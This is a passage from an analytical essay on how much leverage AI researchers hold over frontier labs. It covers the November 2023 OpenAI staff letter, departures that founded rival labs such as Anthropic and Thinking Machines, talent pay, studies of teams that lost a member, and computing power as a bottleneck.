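Refusing to sign brings little benefit in any row, and in the first it might damage a career. The first few hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than the last few hundred. People who signed on Monday morning couldn't be sure that the rest would follow, while by Tuesday an employee was mostly deciding whether to stand out by not signing.

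### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Sutskever is the best-documented case of someone who signed without changing his mind about Altman. He testified at trial that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune. Piedmont Exedra, also reporting on the trial, quotes him calling his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He stayed off the internet that weekend and at first didn't know about the revolt or Microsoft's plans, which suggests the board had badly misjudged its position.

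His signature shows that people could sign the letter without having confidence in Altman. The letter offered a single choice to people with very different worries. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that she signed on safety grounds. A person in her position could easily think that a damaged OpenAI, or a Microsoft team with no nonprofit above it, would be more dangerous than OpenAI under Altman. Similar reasoning may have influenced Toner.

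Campbell didn't get what she hoped for. She told the court she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Nadella's testimony gives some support to this concern. He said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell left when OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024. Her signature had counted as much as that of a colleague who only wanted the tender offer to go through, and neither had any control over the terms of the settlement.

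Fear of collapse was also self-reinforcing. Each new signature made it more likely that a large part of the staff would leave, which made staying look worse for everyone else. An employee who would have been happy to work under Shear in a healthy company had good reason to sign once it seemed that few colleagues would remain.

These motives are hard to rank, because most employees probably had several of them and nobody surveyed the staff at the time. The sworn evidence is strongest for fear of collapse, but it comes from a handful of people, and witnesses are more likely to tell a court that they acted to save the company than for the money. The tender offer gave many employees a clear financial reason to sign the letter, though they might have signed anyway, and the board's silence removed the most obvious reason to refuse.

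### Was the threat a bluff?

Unnamed employees later told Business Insider that the threat was partly a bluff and that staff did not really want to work for Microsoft. The letter's wording is consistent with this, since the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign". Moving to a giant company would also have meant giving up much of what had attracted them to a smaller one.

The signatories who later said anonymously that they had never meant to leave had good reasons to withhold their names. Altman was in charge again, and OpenAI's exit agreements still restricted what people could say after leaving. They may well have been franker than colleagues who spoke on the record. But readers can't tell how many of them there were, how senior they were or whether they knew what others intended. Their claim was also easy to make after the staff had won. The accounts are decent evidence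 that some signatories were bluffing, but they don't show what proportion were.

Other evidence suggests that the threat was at least partly real. Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers had already resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft offered them anything. Microsoft took the prospect of staff leaving seriously enough to form a company and work out what hiring them would cost. The threat could succeed even if most signatories were bluffing. If only a third of the 730 had been willing to go, OpenAI would have lost more than 240 people at once, probably including many of its best researchers, who had the best offers.

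The directors had to decide without knowing which signatories would really leave. Toner's testimony is about whether the board could reasonably believe the threat at the time, and what each employee would actually have done matters little to that question. It matters more for future disputes, because if many of the signatories were bluffing, another board might refuse their demands, particularly if no investor had offered to hire everyone.

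### What the case means for the argument about staff power

The letter is the best example for the view that scarcity gives AI researchers power. The directors had full legal authority to choose the chief executive, but they could not use it against staff they couldn't replace. The case also shows that a whole team has more power than one researcher. The board kept to its decision when Pachocki, who led the company's research, resigned on the Friday, and reversed it only when several hundred people threatened to leave.

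The episode equally supports the view that shares tie researchers to their companies' interests, though not in the usual way. Microsoft had offered to cover the loss of unvested shares, so they did little to discourage anyone from leaving. Instead, the shares gave staff a reason to oppose directors whose decision threatened the company's value. The board's independence from investors was supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure, but because employees also held shares, the pressure came through them.

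The affair is less encouraging for anyone who plans to stay inside a company and use their influence at the decisive moment. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had much more formal power than any safety researcher, and they used it on a matter they considered serious, but all three lost their board seats. They might have done better if they had explained themselves, spoken to Microsoft first or waited until the share sale was over, though each would have given Altman more time to learn of the plan. Sutskever said he had kept his document from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

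A single case can't show which of these forces was necessary, because loyalty to Altman, fear of collapse, financial interest and the wishes of the largest investor all favoured reinstatement, against the board's aims. Separating them would require a similar dispute in which the staff's interests matched the board's aims, and no such case exists. Such a dispute might arise if a board dismissed a popular chief executive whose plans threatened both the nonprofit's mission and the value of employees' shares. If the staff still demanded the chief executive's return, loyalty would look more important than money.

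The November 2023 letter doesn't show whether staff could force a frontier lab to do something that would cost its investors money, such as delaying a major model for safety testing. The staff would have the same scarce skills, and losing 700 of 770 employees would hurt the company just as much. But employees would be risking the value of their own shares, and the chief executive might oppose them. They would also need somewhere else to go, since an investor in Microsoft's position would have little reason to spend $25 billion helping people who wanted to delay the product it was paying for.

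## What departures that founded rival labs changed

Staff who want to delay a model may not find an investor willing to hire them all for that purpose. The most sought-after researchers can also start their own company. This hurts the old employer more than an ordinary resignation, because founders usually take colleagues with them and then compete for the same staff, chips and customers. If exit puts pressure on a firm, founding a rival should put the most pressure on it.

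Founding a rival lab also means joining the race that some founders say they fear, and a new frontier lab might bring an AI catastrophe closer. Anthropic is the best case for weighing these effects, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and the company is old enough to have influenced other companies.

### Who left OpenAI, and why

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told colleagues in December 2020 that he was leaving. His sister Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy, left that winter too, and at least nine other employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Among them were Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, Jack Clark, who ran policy, and Chris Olah, who studied what happens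 inside neural networks. OpenAI lost people who knew how to build very large models and people who worried about those models, and the two groups overlapped.

The parting looked friendly. OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research" and supported the move. Altman said he looked forward to working with the new company, and Amodei told staff that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. Nobody mentioned a dispute, so to the public this was a silent exit, although people who are leaving seldom air their complaints in their old employer's announcement.

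Later accounts describe more conflict. According to The Information, the Amodeis left because of a disagreement about how to run an AI company given the pace of the technology and its possible risks. A Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, also gives safety as a reason but adds old grievances about power and credit. The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, describes a struggle between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman for control of the language models. Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over them, and felt that he was missing out on recognition and important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

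Concern about safety and desire for control are hard to separate as motives. Someone who thinks a colleague is careless with a dangerous technology will naturally want to control it instead, and a person who already wants control has reason to make the same complaint.

In June 2026 Amodei questioned the point of arguing with people when trust and a shared vision are missing (Business Today, 2026). He expected the market and public opinion to decide between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the game between a lab and a researcher, a researcher with a good enough alternative leaves without objecting, even if the lab would have given way. Amodei's alternative was to run a company, but he had already spent years in disputes inside OpenAI, so he had some reason to think more argument would be wasted.

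### What Anthropic did differently

Anthropic announced its first large investment, of $124 million, in May 2021. The round was 6.5 times the average for its stage, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tallinn and Moskovitz had already funded work on the risks of AI, so the founders could begin without a technology giant behind them. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022, a few months before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

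Anthropic became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, whereas OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge. Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers, quoted in Willison (2026), gave its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit, but both wordings leave the directors a great deal of discretion.

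Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose most of its board. In June 2026, before Anthropic listed, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged this a better model than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end it. No public dispute has yet tested the trust as the one in November 2023 tested OpenAI's nonprofit board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the legal form could lead some investors to value the shares less.

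Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to sell products. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then released it in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That September, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing models with those capabilities.

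By 2026 Anthropic had become a much more ordinary competitor in some respects. It bought Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting ads in its chatbot.

### Later foundings

Investors now give new labs far more at the start than Anthropic received.

| Company | Founders | Stated aim or reason | Early money | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues from OpenAI | At first, more research and fewer products; later, safety and trust | $124 million | Frontier lab; listed on the stock market in November 2026 |
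| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, from OpenAI, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | Safe superintelligence before any product | $1 billion | No model released by January 2026; Gross has left for Meta |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati and five others, mostly from OpenAI | AI that people can customise and work with | $2 billion | First open model released in July 2026; four of the six founders have left |
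| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | David Silver, from Google DeepMind | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | Hired six more "cofounders" by September 2026 |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, from Google | Automated experiments in machine learning, science and engineering | $1.2 billion | 43 staff in December 2026; has shown early results to a few companies |

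Safe Superintelligence is the closest to Anthropic in its aims. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Sutskever has said the company might not release a product until it finds a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. But he kept his large stake in OpenAI, so he will profit if OpenAI wins the race.

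Murati has also expressed concern about how companies govern AI. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she argued there are too few structural checks on it. Her company's stated mission, however, is about what kind of AI to build and who should be able to adapt it. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), which introduced the company's first open model, describes building AI that "extends human will and judgment".

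Silver left over research direction. He helped make DeepMind's name with game-playing systems built using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Ineffable is committed to reaching superintelligence by that method. A researcher in that position may have no complaint about safety but want the chips and staff to pursue an idea that the old employer treats as one among many.

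The founding of Discovery Loop barely counts as exit in Hirschman's sense, which requires dissatisfaction. According to Kumar (2026), in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, its founders seem to have left Google on good terms, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested. Like Anthropic, Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so that legal form does not prove there was a dispute over safety. The company is also interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at a race towards such self-improvement.

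Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of its 43 employees. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that the lab had more than 200 individual investors, including Geoffrey Hinton, and received thousands of applications within a day of its launch. When investors are this willing to fund a new lab, a researcher can leave for the opportunity alone, without having a grievance.

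### Whether the old employers changed

OpenAI reorganised when Amodei left. It put Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships, called safety a key part of her role, and said it would put more weight on combining the three kinds of work. Altman said the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger". But the people who left reportedly wanted less product development, and OpenAI went on to do more. It had no strong reason to do what they wanted, because it could still raise money and hire, and the people who had objected were gone.

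The better evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI comes from the safety policies they published three years later. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The policies closely resemble one another, with all three companies undertaking to test models for dangerous capabilities and match their safeguards to the results.

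Governments were also asking for safety policies, however. Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised frameworks of this kind at the next summit, in Seoul. Anthropic may have given the others a model to copy and shown officials that a company could accept such a policy. Without the summits, its rivals might have published theirs later or not at all.

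According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation argued that OpenAI had abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. If that is right, five years of competition from Anthropic didn't make OpenAI keep its original priorities. The magazine relied heavily on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei. Both men now compete with OpenAI, but they wrote much of this material while they worked there, before they had rival companies to promote.

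Google's case is a weaker test of whether leaving wins concessions, because neither Silver nor Dean is known to have asked the company to change its safety policy. Alphabet also owns a stake in Discovery Loop and will gain if it succeeds, so losing people to it puts less pressure on Google.

### Whether concern left with the founders

In the 2020 departures, OpenAI lost a vice-president of safety and several respected safety researchers at once. An executive who was also responsible for products then took on safety. OpenAI rebuilt, hiring Jan Leike in early 2021 and later putting him and Sutskever in charge of the Superalignment team. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, describes how their resignations within hours of each other in May 2024 raised new doubts about OpenAI's safety work.

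By then, people who disliked OpenAI's direction could move to Anthropic. Leike went there that month, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August to concentrate on alignment research. OpenAI therefore lost more people than the original eleven. Each worried researcher still at OpenAI now had an employer in the same city that would offer similar work, good pay and sympathetic colleagues, and so had less reason to stay and push for change.

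Schulman's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is an awkward example of leaving for reasons of conscience, because he left Anthropic within about six months and joined Thinking Machines, according to an update to the LessWrong post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. Some moves that seem to be driven by conscience may owe as much to interest in the next project.

The absence of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI may have mattered most in November 2023. OpenAI's directors considered them as possible replacements for its leadership and discussed a merger, but the talks failed within days. If the Amodeis had still been senior executives at OpenAI, the board would have had people inside who could run the company and perhaps persuade some researchers to stay. But they might equally have lost their earlier disputes and left by then, or decided to back Altman.

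Concern persisted after Anthropic's founders left, as OpenAI staff's public warnings in 2026 show. New employees read the same arguments and see the same models as those who left. But OpenAI seems to have lost experienced, senior objectors, whom managers find hardest to ignore.

### One more competitor

A new lab can speed up AI even if it is careful. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have an independent 30 per cent chance of reaching some dangerous capability this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. Some of OpenAI's researchers then leave to found a third lab. If this only splits OpenAI's effort in two, so that OpenAI and the new lab each have a 15 per cent chance, the overall chance falls slightly, to 49 per cent.

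But founders attract new money, and the old employer hires replacements. If OpenAI and the new lab each have a 20 per cent chance instead, the overall figure rises to 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the effect of a founding depends less on the people who move than on the extra investment and chips that follow them. Anthropic, which began with $124 million and now trains frontier models, has brought in a very large amount of extra investment.

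The companies also react to one another. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, which delayed its release by a few months, but the company's existence apparently helped bring forward the release of ChatGPT, which started a much more intense race. The article doesn't show that OpenAI would have waited long without the rumour, and Google and Meta had language models too.

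Anthropic's founders had done much to start that race before they left. GPT-3, which Amodei directed work on, persuaded much of the industry that bigger models would keep getting better. Staying at OpenAI would not necessarily have slowed the race, since he might have kept building larger models there.

### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Anthropic assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever it does. It argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models to study their problems, and that regulators pay more attention to a company that builds such models. A firm that takes precautions and still wins customers also undermines its rivals' excuse that they can't afford to do the same. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He has argued that if trustworthy companies make up most of the industry, the others will have little choice but to adopt the same standards.

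Researchers who leave to found a rival lab still have a voice from outside, backed by market power. Unlike a resignation letter, the new lab can keep applying pressure for years, and it can show a rival a working example instead of a complaint.

Critics reply that the premise is partly self-fulfilling, because if each founder enters the race in response to existing labs, every new lab confirms the next founder's reasoning. They also doubt that the precautions will survive competition. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, even if its competitors continued. Anthropic was supposed to raise its competitors' standards, but it had concluded that it could not keep its strictest commitment alone. It can reply that a pause by one lab would give the lead to less careful ones, but its competitors would say the same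 if Anthropic asked them to pause.

The norms that spread most clearly, such as published frameworks and tests for dangerous capabilities, required relatively little sacrifice from the companies that adopted them. A harder test would be whether rivals copy a precaution that requires a larger one. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 could provide that test, because it is a real sacrifice for a company with new public shareholders. Whether the delay shifts a norm or only reduces Anthropic's lead will depend on what OpenAI, Google and others do over the coming months.

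### Dependence on investors and computing

Founders who leave a lab no longer answer to its managers, but they come to depend on investors and suppliers. Anthropic started with money from sympathetic individuals, but training frontier models soon required far more than they could provide. According to The State of AI, Google reportedly holds about 14 per cent of the company and Amazon has committed billions. The report also cites a reported agreement under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing until 2029. One month's payment would be ten times Anthropic's entire first funding round. All three companies develop models that compete with Anthropic's.

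Investors that also supply a rival lab's chips may have power over it that doesn't come from votes. Court papers revealed in 2025 that Google's stake in Anthropic carried neither voting rights nor a board seat. But a chip supplier has leverage over a lab much as a scarce researcher does, though the lab can weaken that leverage by using several suppliers.

Thinking Machines depends heavily on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for training AI. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to install at least a gigawatt of its systems, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). It would presumably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. The round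 was still in preparation in November, according to Стаценко (*Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*).

Founders have some power over investors as well. Discovery Loop turned money away, and Sutskever raised a billion dollars while warning that a product might be a long way off. A small lab that wants to try an unusual research idea may be able to choose backers who leave it alone. But once it decides to train frontier models and serve millions of customers, only a few companies can supply what it needs, and most of them are its rivals.

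### Founders who went back

Thinking Machines lost four of its six founders in about a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, and at least one more researcher soon followed. Murati and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure.

Kahn and Goldman give several reasons why new labs struggle to keep people. These labs can offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but those are riskier than shares in OpenAI or Google, and large companies can also offer far more cash. New labs may also have trouble getting enough chips. Thinking Machines had released only one product, a tool for adapting other companies' models, and some staff were frustrated about its direction. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures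 "have more to do with money than otherwise". The same person suspected that OpenAI also wanted to hurt a competitor's fundraising. If so, the poaching would be a response to exit that Hirschman's customers never faced.

Lilian Weng gave a different reason, her health, for leaving Thinking Machines in July 2026. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before and that the stress and workload were "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). A day after she stepped down, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement. Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026, in Chinese) argues that she wanted to give up the unlimited responsibilities of a co-founder but stay in AI research. Her farewell letter said she hoped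 not to be a co-founder in her next job.

Weng was OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety until she left in 2024. Huxiu found no dispute over principle in that first exit, so her return is poor evidence that founders abandon their convictions under commercial pressure. It does show that founding a company has drawbacks that money can't easily offset, since an exceptional researcher may still hate fundraising, hiring and being responsible for everyone's job. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) says that many AI founders are researchers at heart who have put less into their companies than earlier entrepreneurs did. It adds that founders can now sell some of their shares early, which leaves them less reason to wait.

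Thinking Machines was valued at about $12 billion in July 2025, when it had all its founders, and was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion after four of them had left, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Enthusiasm for AI had pushed up valuations generally, and the company had a model to show by then, but the figures still suggest that a lab can keep investors' support after most of its founders leave.

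A researcher whose start-up fails or becomes unbearable can usually get a good job at OpenAI, Meta or Google. This makes founding a lab less of a gamble and the threat to do so more believable. It can also weaken the threat, because the old employer may prefer to let a dissatisfied researcher go and try to rehire them a year or two later, when running a company has lost its appeal.

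## How scarce the researchers are, and how long that will last

A lab may let an unhappy researcher leave and hope to rehire them in a year or two. Arguments about researchers' leverage depend on how often a lab could manage without them in the meantime. Nobody can directly measure *L*, how much a lab loses when someone leaves, but there is indirect evidence in what labs pay, what happened at Google after several well-known people left, and studies of teams that suddenly lost a member. AI systems that do research are also starting to change how well labs can manage without a particular researcher.

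### What Meta offered in 2025

In early 2025, standout researchers at AI labs received pay packages of $5 million or more a year, according to Brookings. After its Llama 4 models disappointed that spring, Meta set out in the summer to hire a new team from its rivals. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

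The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had earlier spent eleven years at Meta. The Wall Street Journal put it at up to $1.5 billion. That total assumed top bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which summarises the Journal's reporting in Chinese. Meta's spokesman called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any package depended on the share price. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since the Journal had reported a maximum. Tulloch refused the offer and joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, so nobody is known to have earned anything close to $1.5 billion.

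Tulloch left Meta after about eleven months. Albergotti (2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*) reported that he had put off his departure until the company launched a new family of models and an AI assistant. He then joined Anthropic to work on making models train and run more efficiently, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026, in Ukrainian). His reasons are not public. If he had wanted to change something at Meta, the weeks before the launch would have been the best time to threaten to leave, but he seems to have timed his departure to spare the company trouble.

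Pay for top researchers rose enormously within about six months, and the number of capable people can't have fallen that fast. Meta was rich, had fallen behind and wanted to catch up. Pay therefore reflects demand as well as scarcity, and it could fall again if Meta lost interest, even if researchers were no easier to replace.

### Why high pay does not show influence over policy

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $100 million a year to one lab and $90 million to a rival. The rival will bid up to $90 million, so the first lab has to pay about that much to keep the researcher. If the researcher leaves anyway, the lab loses work worth $100 million but saves $90 million in pay, so *L* is only $10 million. The lab would rather lose the researcher than make a concession that costs more than $10 million.

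If the researcher agreed to stay for $40 million, *L* would be $60 million, and the lab might accept a delay or an extra round of testing that cost it $50 million. The researcher would in effect be giving up pay to get the concession. A researcher who takes the full value of their scarcity as pay has little left to bargain with. The example leaves out the cost to the lab of its competitor gaining the researcher.

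Researchers bargain over more than money. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, they care deeply about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. These are real forms of influence, but a lab often gains from granting them, because good researchers do better work with more chips. Published accounts of Meta's offers do not mention promises about safety tests, release dates or military customers.

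Very high pay may also change who applies. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about new recruits joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. If he is right, competition over pay could give more leverage to people who are less interested in using it to influence policy.

### What Google lost in 2026

In June 2026, two of Google's best-known researchers announced within days of each other that they were leaving. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026), went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes with AI, went to Anthropic.

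Shazeer had left Google before. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Shazeer helped build an early chatbot there in 2021 and quit in frustration because the company was slow to turn it into a product. He is also thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that called Google bureaucratic and too risk-averse. In 2024 Google got him back through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.ai, but he stayed for less than two years. The payment included a licence for the start-up's technology, so it overstates what Google would have paid for Shazeer alone.

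Scarce researchers do not always push labs to be more careful. When Shazeer first left Google, he wanted it to move faster. Google sped up only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so his criticism and departure had apparently not been enough.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the Monday after the two announcements in June 2026, and Kahn attributes the fall to the announcements. Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so it lost well over $100 billion in value, far more than investors could reasonably have expected two people to contribute. Investors may have taken the departures as a sign that insiders had lost confidence in the lab. Stock markets were also falling worldwide that week over American interest rates, so some of the drop was probably unrelated to the departures.

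The departures' effect on Google's models is even harder to judge. Kahn reports that DeepMind's models had already lost the top places on public leaderboards and that the lab was releasing new ones more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers may have left because the lab was falling behind. Jumper specialised in AI for science, so we would not learn much about Gemini from his absence.

In August, Jeff Dean and three colleagues also left to found Discovery Loop, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press commentary, quotes a Bloomberg columnist as saying that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among its leaders. InternetUA's *Google втрачає ключових творців Gemini та DeepMind* (2026) mentions a delay to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model around the same time. Labs prepare such models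 over many months, so much of what caused the delay probably happened before June, though losing a co-lead near the end could easily have made it worse.

Google's business did not suffer at once. Its cloud revenue had just grown by 82 per cent over the year, 송 (2026) reports in *구글, 클라우드 82% 성장에도 제프 딘·데미스 하사비스 동반 퇴진*. But cloud revenue comes largely from renting out computers and software a company has already built, so damage to Google's research might take years to appear there. The quality of its models in 2027 will be better evidence of any such damage.

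### Studies of teams that suddenly lost a member

Researchers choose when to resign, often when things are going badly, so the effect of a departure is hard to isolate. Economists have avoided this problem by studying premature deaths, which are mostly unrelated to how well a team was doing.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline was largest for co-authors whose subjects were closest to the dead scientist's, while having worked in the same place mattered less, so the loss of the scientist's ideas seems to have mattered more than the loss of their daily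 help.

For *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied ordinary inventors as well as famous ones. They linked American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 and found about 4,700 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. Eight years after a death, the inventor's former collaborators earned 4 per cent less than comparable inventors and had 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations. Colleagues at the same firm who had never invented anything with the person who died did not suffer a similar loss. The losses were largest in close teams, and the three concluded that people become more valuable to each other as they work together.

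If the same held at a lab, a team of eleven would eventually lose about two and a half people's work: all of the missing person's and 15 per cent of each of the other ten's. That would be serious but not crippling. The study also helps to explain why labs try to hire whole groups, and why Microsoft's offer to keep OpenAI's staff together in November 2023 was so attractive.

Losing a leading scientist can also make room for others. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen studied 452 eminent life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After one of these scientists died, former collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more, and these outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A lab that has followed one person's preferred approach for years might likewise find a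 better one after that person leaves.

The people who remain may gain bargaining power too. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied unexpected deaths among employees of small German firms. On average, the firms raised the pay of the remaining workers and kept them for longer. Pay rose more where the firm could find few outsiders with the same skills. By that logic, Shazeer's departure should have given Gemini's remaining leaders more leverage, and so a stronger voice.

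None of these studies measured a firm's willingness to change its policies. They may understate what a lab loses, because a researcher who resigns, unlike an inventor who dies, can take their knowledge to a competitor. They may also overstate it, since a lab can persuade someone who resigns to hand over their work, or rehire them later. The effects also built up over years, in fields where methods change much more slowly than in AI.

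### How many people can do the work

Estimates of the talent pool range from about 100 people, the guess in the Brookings essay, to the 20,900 whom Zeki Data tracks. The Brookings guess covers only people who could make a state-of-the-art model, while Zeki's figure covers a much broader group of researchers and engineers.

The number of people with some relevant experience has clearly grown. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 31 authors in 2020, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000 in 2025. Most of those 3,000 handled one part of the project and couldn't have planned the whole project, but they knew how their part worked, and together they could teach another company a great deal.

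The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a lab can get close to the frontier without hiring famous researchers away from other labs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. But DeepSeek learned from research that other labs had published, and a company that has to reach a new capability first can't do that.

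Researchers at the very top remain scarce partly because knowledge goes out of date. Someone who ran a major training project in 2023 and then spent three years on something else would have a lot to relearn. Labs therefore keep competing for the people who worked on the latest models, and pay repeatedly for the same people. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, for example, went back to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, then left again in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta, according to 凤凰网.

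Researchers who move from one lab to another can badly hurt the lab they leave, but the industry keeps their skills. They may therefore have considerable leverage over an employer that wants to keep up with its rivals, but not over the pace of AI as a whole, unless they stop doing the work.

### Computing power as the other bottleneck

Alphabet planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to a CNBC report quoted in The Week. Paying 200 researchers $50 million each would cost $10 billion, or about 5 per cent of that planned spending.

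Large computing budgets help to explain the high salaries. A researcher who finds a way to get 2 per cent more out of $10 billion worth of chips has saved the company $200 million. The same person would be far less useful at a company with a tenth of the chips. So although labs need researchers to make good use of their computing power, the researchers also depend on the few companies that can supply that much of it.

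Scarce skill in AI extends beyond research, and labs now also compete for the people who build data-centre capacity. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired a series of data-centre specialists from Google, including its head of data-centre design.

In a hypothetical survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The answers are a rough indication that respondents valued a given share of their chips more than the same share of their colleagues, though they would presumably have answered differently if they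 had been asked about losing the best 40 per cent of their team.

A company's ability to reassign chips can also limit the effect of researchers refusing to work on a single project. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to certain training experiments with those models fell by 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. A company facing a strike could do much the same, putting its most expensive equipment to other uses while the disputed project waited.

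### How much of the research AI already does

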